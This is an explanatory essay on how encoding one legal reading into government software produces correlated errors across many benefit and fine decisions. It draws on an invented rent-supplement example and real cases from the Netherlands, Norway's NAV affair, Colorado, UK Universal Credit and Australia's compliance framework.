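# Correlated errors when one encoded rule replaces many caseworkers

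## What changes when one encoded rule replaces many caseworkers?

Public agencies decide very large numbers of individual cases, such as benefit claims, tax returns, licence applications and traffic fines. Officials used to decide these cases themselves, and each had to work out what the rules meant for the person concerned. Since the 1960s agencies have moved much of this work into software. Lawyers and programmers settle on one reading of a legal provision and write it into a program, which applies this encoded rule to every case. If the reading is wrong, the program makes the same mistake in every case with the relevant facts. Errors are correlated when they occur together more often than chance would produce, usually because they have a common cause. Officials also make mistakes, possibly more of them, but the usual assumption is that these differ from one official to another. The move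 to software may affect how much harm mistakes do, how likely anyone is to notice the harm and how it can be repaired.

In an invented example, a country pays low earners a rent supplement of 300 euros a month, reduced by one euro for every two euros of "income in the month" above 1,000. Anna Berg, a cleaner, earns 900 euros every four weeks. She has thirteen paydays a year, so about once a year two fall in the same month. This year, her employer pays her on both 2 May and 30 May.

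How much Anna receives depends on which of the benefits office's three officials handles her file. The first counts money in the month it reaches the bank, so Anna had 1,800 euros in May and gets nothing. The second counts money in the month the claimant earned it. Thirty-one days at Anna's rate come to about 996 euros, so she gets the full 300. The third finds both methods too literal and averages May with April, which gives 1,350 euros and an award of 125.

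Then the ministry buys a program. Its designers have to define "income in the month", and they count income by the date of the bank transfer because that date is already in the data. Anna now gets nothing for May, and neither does anyone else in the country with the same wage and paydays.

### Bias, noise and correlation

Suppose a court later rules that income counts in the month the claimant earned it. The reference answer, which is the award a reviewer would count as correct, is then 300 euros, and any other award is an error.

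Bias is the average distance of decisions from the correct one, in a consistent direction. The three officials award 142 euros on average, so their bias is 158 euros to Anna's disadvantage. Noise is unwanted variation between decisions that should be the same, and here the officials' awards range from 0 to 300 euros. The program has no noise, but its bias in cases like Anna's is 300 euros. If the designers had chosen the second official's reading, the program would have had no bias in these cases either.

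Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, explain bias and noise with teams of friends at a shooting range. One team's shots land close together but away from the bull's-eye, as if the rifle had a bent gunsight. Another team's shots land all over the target. From the back of the target, where the bull's-eye isn't visible, the scatter is still obvious, but a tight cluster in the wrong place looks the same as one in the right place. The benefits office is in the same position. Anyone who compared the three officials' decisions would know that at least two of them were wrong, years before a court ruled on the matter. The program's decisions are all zero, so comparing them would not reveal an error.

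That comparison requires several decisions. Kahneman told Nesterak in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'* that nobody can identify noise in a single judgement, because it is a statistical property of many. Anna cannot tell from her one letter whether she was unlucky with her official or whether the whole country got the same answer.

One mistake reveals more about the next when errors are correlated than when they are scattered. Suppose a workmate who earns the same wage as Anna hears that she got nothing. If officials decide the claims, the errors are scattered and the workmate learns little, because another official may well read the rule differently. If the program decides them, the workmate knows that their own claim will also get nothing.

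Correlated errors often occur together with bias, but they need not produce it. If wages are counted by date of transfer, a cleaner at the same firm who earns 1,100 euros every four weeks receives about 39 euros too much in April and 191 too little in May. Across a large population, such overpayments and underpayments could cancel out, leaving an average error close to zero, even though the same line of code caused them all.

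Moving from officials to software usually changes three things at once: how often decisions are wrong, how alike the errors are, and how many people one decision-maker reaches. Arguments about automation tend to conflate them, which makes it easy to credit or blame one for the effects of another, but each can change separately. A program might get 2 claims in 100 wrong where officials got 5 wrong, with all of its errors being of one kind. Officials who learned the job from the same mistaken circular would make similar errors, although each handles only a few hundred files. A program used in one small town reaches few people, however uniform its mistakes. OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), written by the office that drafts Australia's federal legislation, separates two of these by listing less accurate decisions as one risk of automated systems and "a large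 volume of inaccurate decisions made in a short period" as another.

### From the street to the system

The office with three officials is a street-level bureaucracy, an agency whose front-line officials decide individual cases and have some freedom in applying the rules. The idea began with a conference paper on police officers, teachers and lower-court judges, *Toward a Theory of Street-Level Bureaucracy* (Lipsky, 1969). It observed that these officials deal with citizens all day, have considerable independence and can greatly affect a client's life, but often lack the time and information the job requires, so they rely on routines and shortcuts. *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (Lipsky, 1980) concluded that their individual decisions together become the agency's policy. The book also held that rules, directives from above and occupational norms shape officials' choices, and credited these with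 the standardisation that public programmes achieve. Even in this founding account, then, officials have shared reasons to decide cases the same way, which can also lead them to make the same errors.

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how computers changed large "decision-making factories", agencies that handle thousands of cases under a legal framework. It excludes teaching, nursing and most police work. Its main example is Dutch student grants. In the old State Student Grants Department, officials estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, telephoned students to ask how they were getting on, and gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. The head of the department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for an education.

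The agency got its first computers in the mid-1960s to store data and print officials' decisions. Automating one step forced it to standardise the steps before it. By the early 1980s, officials could do little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed. In 1986 a new Student Finance Act specified the assessment in great detail. After that, staff typed in the students' forms, and the computer made the decision and printed it. A person looked at an application only if the student lodged a formal objection. Bovens and Zouridis call this stage a screen-level bureaucracy. After another reorganisation around 1996, applicants increasingly entered their own data, and the typists began to disappear too. The agency was turning into a system-level bureaucracy, in which software decides the cases and the people who design it have the discretion officials once had.

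The change came more abruptly with traffic fines. Until 1990 a police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, a public prosecutor could lower the fine or drop the case, and a judge could weigh the circumstances. Then the Netherlands moved traffic offences from criminal to administrative law. Cameras photographed number plates, police clerks entered the data, and a new central collection agency's computers sent out fixed fines. Under the old system, a driver who could prove that a traffic sign had been missing might get a reduction. The new law did not allow such reductions, and the agency had no staff to consider them.

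In both agencies, the freedom to interpret the rules passed from caseworkers to system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts, who chose the definitions, settled what vague terms meant and decided how one process linked to another. Bovens and Zouridis briefly mention that the designers of the student finance system built in a reading of the travel expense rules that the administrative court did not accept. That error affected every student to whom the reading applied, whereas a single official's misreading would have affected only the students in that official's caseload.

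A provision with an if/then structure is easier to turn into a decision tree than one that lists interests for an official to weigh. But Anna's supplement looks like pure if/then arithmetic, and four ordinary words in it caused the trouble. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, attribute the shift to system-level bureaucracy to what they call hand-coded systems, whose rules are written by people instead of learned by a computer from data. They point out that even a fully legible rule can have effects that nobody intended. For example, a rule that refuses a benefit after more than six months of continuous unemployment may exclude women who took maternity leave.

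### What the later account changed

*Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) returns to the subject with two newer Dutch cases, child benefit and income tax. The 2002 article had described human involvement in individual cases at the system level as "none", but in 2014 the computer made 77% of the child benefit decisions, in a scheme with just under two million claimants. Officials made the rest, either because the system had flagged a possible fraud or because the case had a foreign element and the data were incomplete. For income tax, the computer decided about 90% of 11 million returns a year. A misreading of the law in that program could in principle reach nearly ten million returns, though it would do harm only in those where the misread rule applied.

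Officials also kept more discretion than the first account described. In complicated areas of law, they can still influence the result by choosing how to enter the facts of a case. This discretion is harder to see than the old kind, and it means that two people in identical circumstances may get different answers from the same program.

Power over the design of the systems had spread to more people. The traffic fine agency no longer relied on one large system built by a central project team. It housed a small group of software developers within walking distance of the main office and let them propose improvements. Data analysts, a newer profession, searched the files for patterns and suggested which cases to check. Formally, ministers and senior managers still had to approve whatever the engineers proposed, but it is doubtful how much control that approval gives them. In both cases, Zouridis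 and colleagues found the decision rules virtually untraceable, because the systems had been built up piece by piece over many years and even IT experts could not separate the rules from the rest of the process. The person who decided what a term means may have left long ago, and the people now in charge may not know that anyone made a choice.

The agencies' decisions had also become linked. When a municipality registers a birth, the record goes to the child benefit agency, whose decision prompts a third body to start preparing a means-tested supplement. An agency later in the chain can therefore treat a mistake made at the start as fact.

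Screen-level arrangements, in which software assists but an officer still decides, also persist. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of the Canadian government's register of AI systems, describes tools that summarise documents, or that highlight the "essential details" of a case for officers who review applications to employ temporary foreign workers. It concludes that such tools shift the officer's discretion from interpretation to verification and make interpretation subtly more uniform. Errors may therefore become more alike well before software takes over the decision.

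### The case for automating

The old grants office is a fair argument for software. Bovens and Zouridis remark that an expert system does not look out of the window to see whether the applicant has come by car. Its decision also doesn't depend on which official takes the file. When people decide, that dependence can be extreme. Kahneman and colleagues cite randomly assigned American asylum cases in which one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%. Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm*, argues that algorithms eliminate noise and to that extent prevent unequal treatment and reduce errors.

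Encoding rules can also affect speed and cost. *iDecide* (Perry and Smith, 2014) describes a system for Australian veterans' compensation claims that guides staff through more than 2,000 pages of legislation and 9,700 rules. The department came to decide 30% more claims a year with 30% fewer staff, and saved about $6 million annually. These figures don't measure accuracy, and the system assisted officials rather than replacing them. Bovens and Zouridis cite research by Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson, who found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when an expert system supported them fully. Most errors arose where the support was incomplete and officials relied on it too much. If that holds generally, a partly automated office may do worse than either a fully automated one or a traditional one.

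Equal treatment does not prevent shared errors. The program treats Anna exactly as it treats others in her position, and all of them lose 300 euros. Both Sunstein and Olivier Sibony, Kahneman's co-author, accept that an algorithm can have a systematic error of its own. In *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, an interview with Sperling-Magro and Fusaro, Sibony recommends making sure that algorithms are free of bias rather than rejecting them. An agency should also want some variation in its decisions. The prosecutor who lowered a fine because a sign was missing was responding to a real difference between two drivers. A fixed fine removes that response along with arbitrary differences, so every driver fined where the sign is missing pays the same unjustified amount.

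The whims may not all have been individual. The 2002 article describes the smaller grant for girls who could sew as one of the judgements officials made about particular students. In 2020, Zouridis and colleagues describe it as an informal code within the organisation that lowered the grants of women students as a group. If the later description is right, the office had a correlated error that software did not cause.

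Coglianese and Lai (2022) argue in *Assessing Automated Administration* that a common algorithm may be easier to correct than many officials are to retrain. Anna's case supports this for future claims. Once the designers change the definition of income, every later claim like hers will be decided correctly, whereas a memo to several hundred officials would leave some of them counting by payday for years. But changing the definition does not pay anyone for the months already decided.

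## Were caseworkers' errors ever independent of one another?

Anna's three officials are invented, but real officials also disagree. Researchers have measured how much by studying cases that could have gone to any of several people. Their results are the main evidence that human errors vary from person to person.

### How much depends on who decides

In *Refugee Roulette*, Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007) studied American asylum decisions at four levels, from the first interview at an asylum office to the federal courts of appeals. They argue that the most important moment in many cases is when a clerk randomly assigns the file. Because assignment is random, two judges in the same court should receive similar mixes of strong and weak claims over a large caseload, so a lasting gap between their grant rates must come from the judges.

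Between January 2000 and August 2004, 54% of applicants won asylum in San Francisco and 12% in Atlanta, against a national average of 40%. Reason's *Oh, to Be Chinese in Orlando*, which reports these figures, notes that applicants from China do better than applicants from Haiti, so some of the gap may reflect who applies in each city. The study behind these figures therefore also compared judges with the average of their own court while holding nationality constant. Female judges granted asylum in 54% of cases and male judges in 37%, according to a chart that Pickens (2019) drew from the study in *Asylum grant rates by judge's gender and previous work experience*. The rate was 64% for women who had once worked for a non-governmental organisation and about 35% for men who had worked for the government or the immigration service.

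Disability benefits show a similar pattern on a smaller scale. In *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?*, Maestas, Mullen and Strand (2013) estimated how American disability insurance affects employment by matching applicants to their examiners, some of whom allow more claims than others. They treated the assignment of examiners as random after accounting for observable characteristics. They estimated that for 23% of applicants, the choice of examiner could decide whether they got the benefit. Employment in this group would have been 28 percentage points higher without the benefit. The estimates don't show which of these applicants met the legal criteria.

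In a noise audit, everyone judges the same case, so random assignment isn't needed. Kahneman describes one at an insurance company in an interview quoted in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019). The company wrote up realistic, routine cases, such as a financial firm seeking cover against fraud, and about fifty underwriters priced each one. The measure of disagreement is the difference between two randomly chosen underwriters' premiums, divided by the average of the two. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our Big Problem Noise* gives the example of quotes of $9,500 and $16,700, which differ by $7,200, or 55% of their $13,100 average. The median difference among the underwriters was also 55%, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*. For the adjusters who decide what to pay out on claims, the median was 43%. When Kahneman and his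 co-authors asked 828 senior executives how much variation they would expect, the median answer was 10%.

As with Anna's three officials, such gaps prove that some decisions are wrong, but not which ones. Given the same hundred files, the asylum judges with grant rates of 5% and 88% would disagree on at least 83. If the law has one right answer for each file, one judge is wrong every time they disagree, so together they make at least 83 errors. Either judge might have made all of these errors, or they might have split them in any proportion. They may also both be wrong on the files where they agree, of which there are at most 17.

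The assumption of one right answer can be challenged, because two different decisions may both be lawful where the law leaves room for judgement. The immigration scholar Stephen Legomsky concluded in his response to the asylum study, described in Washington University in St. Louis' *Repairing the U.S. asylum system*, that some inconsistency may have to be accepted. But the law probably doesn't leave enough room for grant rates of both 5% and 88%.

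### What a comparison of officials leaves out

None of these studies can show that officials' errors are independent, because they measure only how much officials differ from one another. Suppose each official's error has one part that all colleagues share and another that is personal. The shared part cancels out when we subtract one official's judgment of a case from another's. If every underwriter at the insurance company priced fraud risk $2,000 too high, the two quotes would still be $7,200 apart. So the studies show that the personal part is often large, but not that the shared part is small.

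If the outcome depended on the examiner for 23% of disability applicants, then for roughly 77% it made no difference who handled the file. The examiners may have agreed in those cases because the answer was obvious, or because they had all learned to make the same mistake.

Even the asylum figures show some correlation between judges' decisions. Judges with similar careers lean the same way, so if one former immigration official errs in one direction, another is more likely to do the same. Each judge's own decisions are also correlated. An applicant assigned to a judge who grants asylum in 5% of cases faces much the same problem as one assessed by a badly designed program, except that the program would affect applicants across the whole country.

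A common influence can also make decisions less alike. TRAC's *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned*, an analysis of court records by a research centre at Syracuse University, reports that management pressure to clear a backlog increased the differences between judges in other administrative courts. Training is meant to reduce such differences, and *Refugee Roulette* recommends more of it, along with stronger appellate review, rather than quotas. Good training would reduce the personal part of judges' errors, but its effect on the shared part depends on whether the trainers have understood the law.

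Benefit agencies do more than courts to make their staff decide alike. They write manuals, train people to use them, and have supervisors and lawyers settle doubts. If the manual is wrong, these practices spread the mistake. Australian welfare staff, for instance, spent years averaging claimants' earnings across fortnights, which was unlawful, and Dutch courts long shared the tax office's harsh reading of the law on childcare benefits. In Norway, a public inquiry found that officials had written such an error into a manual and that people had gone to prison because of it.

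### The Norwegian benefits affair

Norway's National Insurance Act requires people on sickness benefit, attendance allowance or work assessment allowance to stay in Norway. (Work assessment allowance supports people who can't work because of illness while they try to return.) But Norway belongs to the European Economic Area (EEA), which extends the EU's single market beyond its members, and EEA law takes precedence over the Act. In June 2012 a new European social security regulation took effect in Norway, and under its Article 21 people keep these benefits when they live or stay in another EEA country.

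The Norwegian Labour and Welfare Administration, NAV, applied Article 21 only to people who moved abroad. It ignored the regulation for everyone else, who needed permission to travel and could normally get it for no more than four weeks a year. NAV stopped the benefits of people who travelled without permission, claimed money back and reported those with the largest debts to the police for fraud.

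The official inquiry *Blindsonen* ("The Blind Spot", Norges offentlige utredninger, 2020) traces the mistake to the circulars that NAV's directorate uses to instruct its caseworkers. In 2012 specialists in each benefit, who had no particular expertise in EEA law, drafted the new chapters on it. They worked from a table that matched the articles of the old and new regulations, and from a general understanding, shared by the ministry, that little of substance had changed. They did ask whether Article 21 covered more kinds of travel than before. One of them told the committee that it had seemed drastic to recommend a reading under which the Norwegian rule would hardly apply to anyone. They chose the narrow reading, partly because they expected the National Insurance Court, which hears benefit appeals, to correct them if necessary. An official who knew EEA law compiled the chapters but could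 not check everything in them. Nothing in the finished circular indicated to caseworkers that the drafters had been unsure.

The health directorate wrote another chapter of the same circular, on medical expenses abroad. It defined a temporary stay correctly and gave tourist trips as an example. Apparently nobody compared the two chapters and noticed that they interpreted the same word in incompatible ways.

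NAV wrote its circulars so that caseworkers could decide most cases without consulting other legal sources, and many caseworkers had no legal training. *Blindsonen* cites interviews that Jon Bing published in 1973, according to which local social security offices used the circulars as their only written source and opened the statute only to find the right circular. Aina Kane similarly found in 2018 that staff copied passages from circulars and standard templates into their decisions. Caseworkers who thought a circular was wrong were supposed to report it to their superiors rather than depart from it.

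Yet some NAV offices were stricter than others about trips within the four-week limit. According to *Blindsonen*, these differences came from different understandings of the Norwegian rule, not of the European one. This illustrates the formula from the previous pages. A noise audit of NAV would have found the disagreement over the four weeks and might have led managers to enforce the limit more evenly, even though they had no right to enforce it in many of these cases.

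### Who else made the mistake

Several institutions could have caught the error, but for years none did. Prosecutors generally accepted NAV's assessment without examining whether the accused had been entitled to the benefit. The committee went through 99 criminal cases and found no sign that a judge had recognised the importance of EEA law. One defence lawyer who raised it was told that the accused had to follow "Norwegian rules". In 2017 the Supreme Court sentenced a man to 75 days in prison for drawing work assessment allowance during trips to Italy. A lower court had given him 45 hours of community service, reasoning that NAV would have approved many of the trips if he had asked. The Supreme Court rejected that argument, and nobody in the case seems to have asked whether he needed approval at all.

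The prosecutors and courts inherited much of their error from NAV, so it would be misleading to count their failures as separate from the agency's. They also read the same statute, whose rules on staying in Norway gave no sign that European law might override them. Textbooks and legal research didn't point this out either. NAV (2019) acknowledged that it had approached the rules from Norwegian legal tradition when it should have started from Norway's EEA obligations, and most Norwegian lawyers had presumably learned that tradition too.

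A less innocent explanation comes from *Hvem skal passe på rettsstaten?* ("Who will look after the rule of law?"), a Norwegian scholarly work, which argues that EEA law conflicted with a policy everyone agreed on, getting benefit recipients back to work. The inquiry observes that successive governments had concentrated on efficiency, fraud and limiting benefit payments abroad. If that is why nobody looked, the officials' errors had a deeper common cause than the circular, and caseworkers with no manual might have made the same mistake.

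### How it came out

NAV had an early chance to correct itself. A lawyer who worked in both Norway and Spain lost his sickness benefit in 2010 because of his time in Spain. He appealed to the National Insurance Court, lost, and sued. In February 2013, shortly before the hearing, NAV paid him the benefit, citing his right to free movement. It did not change the circular and, as far as the committee could discover, did not tell the National Insurance Court. Staff questioned NAV's handling of Article 21 in three posts on its internal forum in 2014 and 2015, but none of the posts reached the directorate.

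In June 2017 a panel of the National Insurance Court considered the case of a woman who had stayed in Spain on sickness benefit. The panel read Article 21 for itself, noted that the wording covers people who stay in another country as well as those who settle there, and doubted that the circular was right. By the end of 2018 the tribunal had overturned at least nine NAV decisions on this ground, but other panels still missed the error and upheld NAV. Because the judges differed, some of them caught the error, but NAV took the mixed results to mean that the law was unclear, which helped the error persist.

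The matter did not progress until November 2018, when the tribunal announced that it would refer the question to the EFTA Court, which interprets EEA law for Norway. In March 2019 the ministry told NAV to change its practice. NAV at first planned to do so only for the future, until its fraud unit warned in July that innocent people might have been convicted. A court convicted another benefit recipient on 17 September, before the government made the affair public on 28 October.

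By July 2020 NAV estimated that the error had affected more than 4,000 people. NAV had wrongly told about 1,100 of them to repay benefits, on average 92,000 kroner each, and had wrongly refused, cut or stopped the benefits of about 3,000. The total came to about 200 million kroner. NAV thought that 75 people might have been wrongly convicted or too harshly sentenced, while the prosecuting authority found legal errors in 89 judgments. These were interim estimates, mostly for the period after June 2012. Two members of the committee dissented from parts of its account, including its view of the law before that date. The committee did not examine NAV's case files. It judged how closely caseworkers followed the circulars from the circulars themselves and from what staff said.

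### What software would have added

If NAV had put the 2012 circular into a program, most of these people would have received the same decision, because the mistake was already in one text that thousands of decisions followed. Caseworkers still decided the cases, but NAV had acquired tools to track IP addresses, which made it easier to notice that someone was abroad. That probably caused the misreading to affect more people.

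A program would have differed from the caseworkers mainly in marginal cases. One man told the committee that he often spent weekends at a holiday home abroad and believed that his local office had agreed to it. Another recipient felt that the local office "worked for me" until other units took over. If they remembered correctly, their caseworkers were more generous than the circular allowed, and so came closer to what European law required, probably without knowing it. A program would not have made such exceptions, but it also would not have been stricter than the circular about a two-week holiday, as a strict office might have been.

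Software therefore changes much less in an agency like NAV than it would in the American asylum courts. There, a single encoded rule would replace judges who differ enormously, and any error in the rule would replace all their personal errors. At NAV, the manual had already replaced most of the caseworkers' personal errors with its own. Software could remove only the remaining departures from the manual, whether caseworkers made them out of carelessness, prejudice, kindness or a better understanding of the law. Those departures gave only weak protection in Norway, since both of the men with obliging local offices later received demands to pay the money back.

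## How does one coding choice become an error in every case it touches?

Specialists at NAV wrote the agency's misreading into a circular, and caseworkers applied the circular. An encoded rule goes through more stages between the statute and the first live decision: policy guidance, a specification (a description, written for programmers, of what the program must do), code and tests. Different people work at each stage, often from what the previous group wrote rather than from the statute.

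### From statute to decision

Anna's rent supplement shows how the meaning can change on the way. Her statute refers to "income in the month" but doesn't say which month a wage belongs to. The official who writes the guidance has to give staff a rule, and chooses "count wages when paid". This adds to the law, but only someone who compares the two texts will notice. Suppose the guidance also includes an instruction to recheck any month in which the wage seems unusual.

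The analyst who writes the specification turns "when paid" into the date of the bank transfer. The instruction to look again is harder to convert, because the specification must state how large a change is unusual and which official will check it. Nobody has decided either point, so the analyst leaves the instruction out. The official who wrote the guidance could spot the omission, but only by reading a technical document closely enough to notice that the instruction is missing.

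The programmer decides whatever the specification leaves open. If a transfer leaves the employer's bank on 31 May and reaches Anna's on 1 June, the program has to assign it to one month or the other, and the programmer may not know that the choice affects anyone's legal rights. Testers run sample cases and compare the results with the answers they expect. If they derive those answers from the specification, Anna's award of zero for May passes. They would catch the mistake only if they worked out the expected answers from the statute. If they miss it, Anna is the next person who could notice it, once the program is live.

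Citron (2008), in *Technological Due Process*, gives several reasons to expect such shifts. Programming languages have smaller vocabularies than human ones. Programmers seldom know benefit law, and governments often hire the same designers for many different programmes, which makes specialist knowledge less likely. American food stamp law, for example, limited unemployed adults without children to three months of help, but with six exceptions that referred to further exceptions. A programmer might be tempted to code the three-month limit and leave out the exceptions. Officials can also distort the law when an informal office habit ends up in the program. Technical staff can also influence the policy itself. Citron cites a legal aid worker's account of IT specialists in Massachusetts who talked officials out of benefit policies that would have been difficult and expensive to automate.

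Sometimes the mistake is in a form rather than a formula. In 2005 Florida's online benefits application asked people to choose their status from a menu that had no option for a relative applying on a child's behalf, although state law allowed such applications. The online form was the only way to apply, and caseworkers could not override it, so these relatives could not apply and were never formally refused.

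Gules-Guctas's *How Do Algorithmic Decision‐Making Systems Used in Public Benefits Determinations Fail?* analyses 71 American court dockets in which people contested algorithm-based decisions about disability, unemployment and nutrition benefits. It traces departures from the law to flawed data, poor design choices and limits inherent in the systems, any of which can cause a statute to be mistranslated into computer logic. It concludes that agencies need joint legal, organisational and technical oversight, because later repairs treat each failure as a separate glitch. Dockets record only disputes that reached court, so they are better evidence of how such systems fail than of how often.

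### Nine hundred wrong rules in Colorado

The simplest failure is a program that contradicts a clear law. Colorado's benefits system handled Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), food stamps and other programmes. State programmers wrote the rules into decision tables, and a contractor, EDS, built the engine that applied them. Citron, citing the state's notes on its corrections, reports that programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the system between September 2004 and April 2007.

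One rule encoded in Colorado's benefits system denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer if their income or assets exceeded limits that appeared in neither federal nor state law. Another denied it to pregnant women because they were "not in an approved facility". The system also stopped food stamps for people with past drug problems, although Colorado law did not permit this, and would not accept a phone bill as a household expense. An error in claimants' favor gave food stamps to college students who worked less than the required twenty hours a week.

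Each wrong rule produced its own group of correlated errors. Because there were 900 such groups, someone who sampled a few dozen files might have thought the system's errors were varied, even though every patient affected by the cancer rule had the same problem.

The correct rules were available throughout in statutes and federal regulations. A 2005 review by the consultancy Deloitte attributed the wrong rules partly to programmers who had misinterpreted policy. Testing could have exposed them, but EDS did not test the system for policy errors. State staff had written the tables and a contractor had built the engine, so each may have assumed that the other had checked the tables against the law.

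Citron puts the number of wrong eligibility decisions and benefit calculations in the hundreds of thousands. State auditors found at least one error in 72% of the food stamp applications they sampled and 41% of the Medicaid cases. Those percentages may include caseworkers' mistakes as well as errors caused by wrong rules.

In principle, correcting one line of a table would have fixed every later case, which is the advantage Coglianese and Lai see in a common algorithm. But although a newspaper reported the problem with the cancer rule in May 2005, the state didn't correct it until March 2007. In the meantime, caseworkers entered fictitious data to make the system give the right result, and officials published 5,943 pages of instructions for working around its errors. Getting the correct benefit then presumably depended on whether a claimant's caseworker knew the relevant page, which would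 have brought back some of the old variation between caseworkers.

### Two paydays in one month

Anna's problem has a close British counterpart, in which the program did exactly what the regulations required. Universal Credit is a monthly benefit for people who are out of work or on low pay. Its regulations base a claimant's earnings on "the actual amounts received" in an assessment period, which is a month counted from the date of the claim. Danielle Johnson, a school dinner lady with a young daughter, claimed on 31 August 2017, so each of her periods ran from the last day of one month to the second-to-last day of the next. Her employer paid her £472 on the last working day of the month. When a month ended on a weekend, she was paid before the last day, so her wages counted in the previous period.

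The Court of Appeal's judgment in *Secretary of State for Work And Pensions v Johnson & Ors* (2020) describes how this affected a claimant with the same assessment periods who was paid at the end of each month. Of the twelve periods that began between 31 December 2017 and 30 November 2018, five contained one wage, three contained two and four contained none.

These swings do not cancel out. In 2018 Johnson had a work allowance of £192 per period, and each pound she earned above it reduced her benefit by 63 pence. Over two ordinary periods, the reductions came to £353. When both wages landed in the same period, the reduction was £474, because the other period had no wages and its allowance went unused. She lost £121 each time this happened, or about £480 in a year with four such periods, which fits her own estimate of £500. In *Fatally upsetting the computer*, a commentary on the case, Meers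 puts the loss at £1,168 a year under the higher allowance that applied from April 2020. That figure is the full value of four allowances, and the benefit lost would be 63% of it, about £736.

A lower court decided in 2019 that the department in charge had misread its own regulations and should have adjusted for wages that belonged to another month. The Court of Appeal held instead that the department had read them correctly, and that counting money when it arrives is sensible for most claimants, such as a tradesman who receives a lump sum at the end of a job. But it ruled that the department had broken the law by refusing to add an exception for people on regular monthly pay. It found that refusal irrational, meaning that no reasonable minister would have struck the balance that way, which is a very high threshold in English law.

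A tester who compared the program with the regulations would therefore have found nothing wrong. The fault was in the regulations, and finding it required comparing them with their purpose, which was to make work pay. Claire Woods, another of the claimants, turned down a promotion because being paid the higher wage twice in one period would have left her with no Universal Credit for that month.

The designers had come close to noticing the problem. Slides from a January 2012 workshop estimated that weekends and bank holidays would affect 30 million benefit payments a year, and recommended paying claimants early when that happened, "much like in work", so somebody knew that employers moved paydays too. But the documents before the court did not show that anyone had told the minister how this would affect the calculation. Officials had told him that the computer might flag large swings in earnings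 for investigation, but nobody included the feature. One official also seems to have assumed, in evidence, that employers who paid early would still report the contractual payday to the tax authority, as tax guidance asked them to. If they had, the problem would have disappeared for people whose contracts named the last day of the month, though perhaps not for those, like Johnson, whose contracts named the last working day.

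By the time of the case, the department objected to an exception mainly because the system could not easily accommodate one. The official responsible for Universal Credit testified that the IT had already cost £1.3 billion and that a second calculator would require a complete rebuild costing at least many hundreds of millions of pounds. The head of service design put the minimum cost at about £7.35 million, excluding the savings that would be lost by delaying the programme. Staff could instead adjust claims by hand, but each claim would take an hour and a half and the risk of mistakes would be higher.

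The judges accepted that automation saved money that could go into benefits, and that a scheme for millions of people needs simple rules that will sometimes be harsh. But this hardship was common, served no policy and was predictable, since anyone can work out decades ahead which months will end on a weekend. Lady Justice Rose did not believe it was impossible to program the computer to recognise two similar payments around the end of a period and move one of them. The department had already amended the regulations many times without "fatally upsetting the computer".

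The figures support her. Perhaps 85,000 claimants were affected, so the lower estimate is about £86 each, less than Johnson lost every time her payday moved. The higher estimate would have made the department's case much stronger, and the gap between the two suggests that the department did not really know what an exception would cost. One of Anna's three officials made a similar adjustment unprompted, by averaging two months, but once a rule is in software, making an exception requires a budget.

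In October 2020 the Department for Work and Pensions told Parliament that new regulations would let it move a reported wage to a different assessment period. They took effect on 16 November, less than five months after the judgment, but were not retroactive. So a hospital records assistant who had received no Universal Credit for four periods that year, because two paydays fell in each, had to appeal. In *JN v SSWP (UC)* (2023), the Upper Tribunal held that the department's decisions for those periods had been unlawful when made and that it would have to make them again.

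### A new law and an old program

A program can also be right when it goes live and become wrong later. Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework penalises people on unemployment benefits who repeatedly miss appointments, job searches and other required tasks. After enough failures they enter a "penalty zone", where a third failure costs them four weeks' payments, after which they must apply again. An officer at Services Australia, which pays the benefits, considered whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If the officer thought not and recorded the failure, the computer cancelled the payment at once. When the framework began in 2018, this matched the Social Security (Administration) Act, under which the government "must" impose the penalty in those circumstances.

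On 8 April 2022 an amendment changed "must" to "may". Officers now also had to consider whether cancellation was an appropriate response. Someone who missed a morning appointment but turned up that afternoon, for instance, might deserve to keep the payment. But nobody changed the software, so it still cancelled the payment as soon as the officer recorded the failure. This left officers no point at which to consider whether cancellation was appropriate, and they did not consider it.

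The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reconstructs how this happened. The employment department, which was responsible for the policy, saw the amendment as bringing the law into line with existing practice, so it planned no changes to the process. Its policy staff thought its lawyers understood how the automation worked, while the lawyers thought the policy staff understood what the new wording meant. In April 2021, Services Australia asked what removing "must" would involve and called it "critically important" to meet. The two sides met four days later. The department then wrote that the bill was meant to support existing processes and that it understood there would be no impact on Services Australia. The investigators found no record of any further objection.

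Later checks relied on the same assumption. The department tested whether new releases of the software followed its business rules, but the investigators found no assurance that these tests compared the software with the law. Services Australia had a quality check for decisions without a legal basis, but it was unlikely to catch these cancellations because the agency assumed the automated step was lawful.

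Officers working without the software might not have done better. Their guidance hadn't changed either, and NAV's caseworkers followed an outdated reading of the law for years though no program compelled them to. But without the software, an officer who had read the amended Act could at least have let a payment continue. With it, an officer who wanted to do that would have had to record an excuse that he or she did not accept.

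Outside lawyers advising the department on another matter raised the problem in September 2023, two months after a royal commission reported on Robodebt, an earlier automated welfare scheme. The department received draft advice in March 2024 and stopped the cancellations on 4 July 2024. By then, 985 cancellations had affected 964 people. (A figure of 9,642 in the trade press is wrong and probably comes from a footnote number printed directly after 964.) First Nations people made up 46% of those affected but, on average, 16% of people using the employment service.

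Fixing code can also introduce new errors. While the lawyers were still at work, the department discovered that its fixes for two unrelated faults in the same system had created a third, which wrongly imposed 99 penalties on 73 people.

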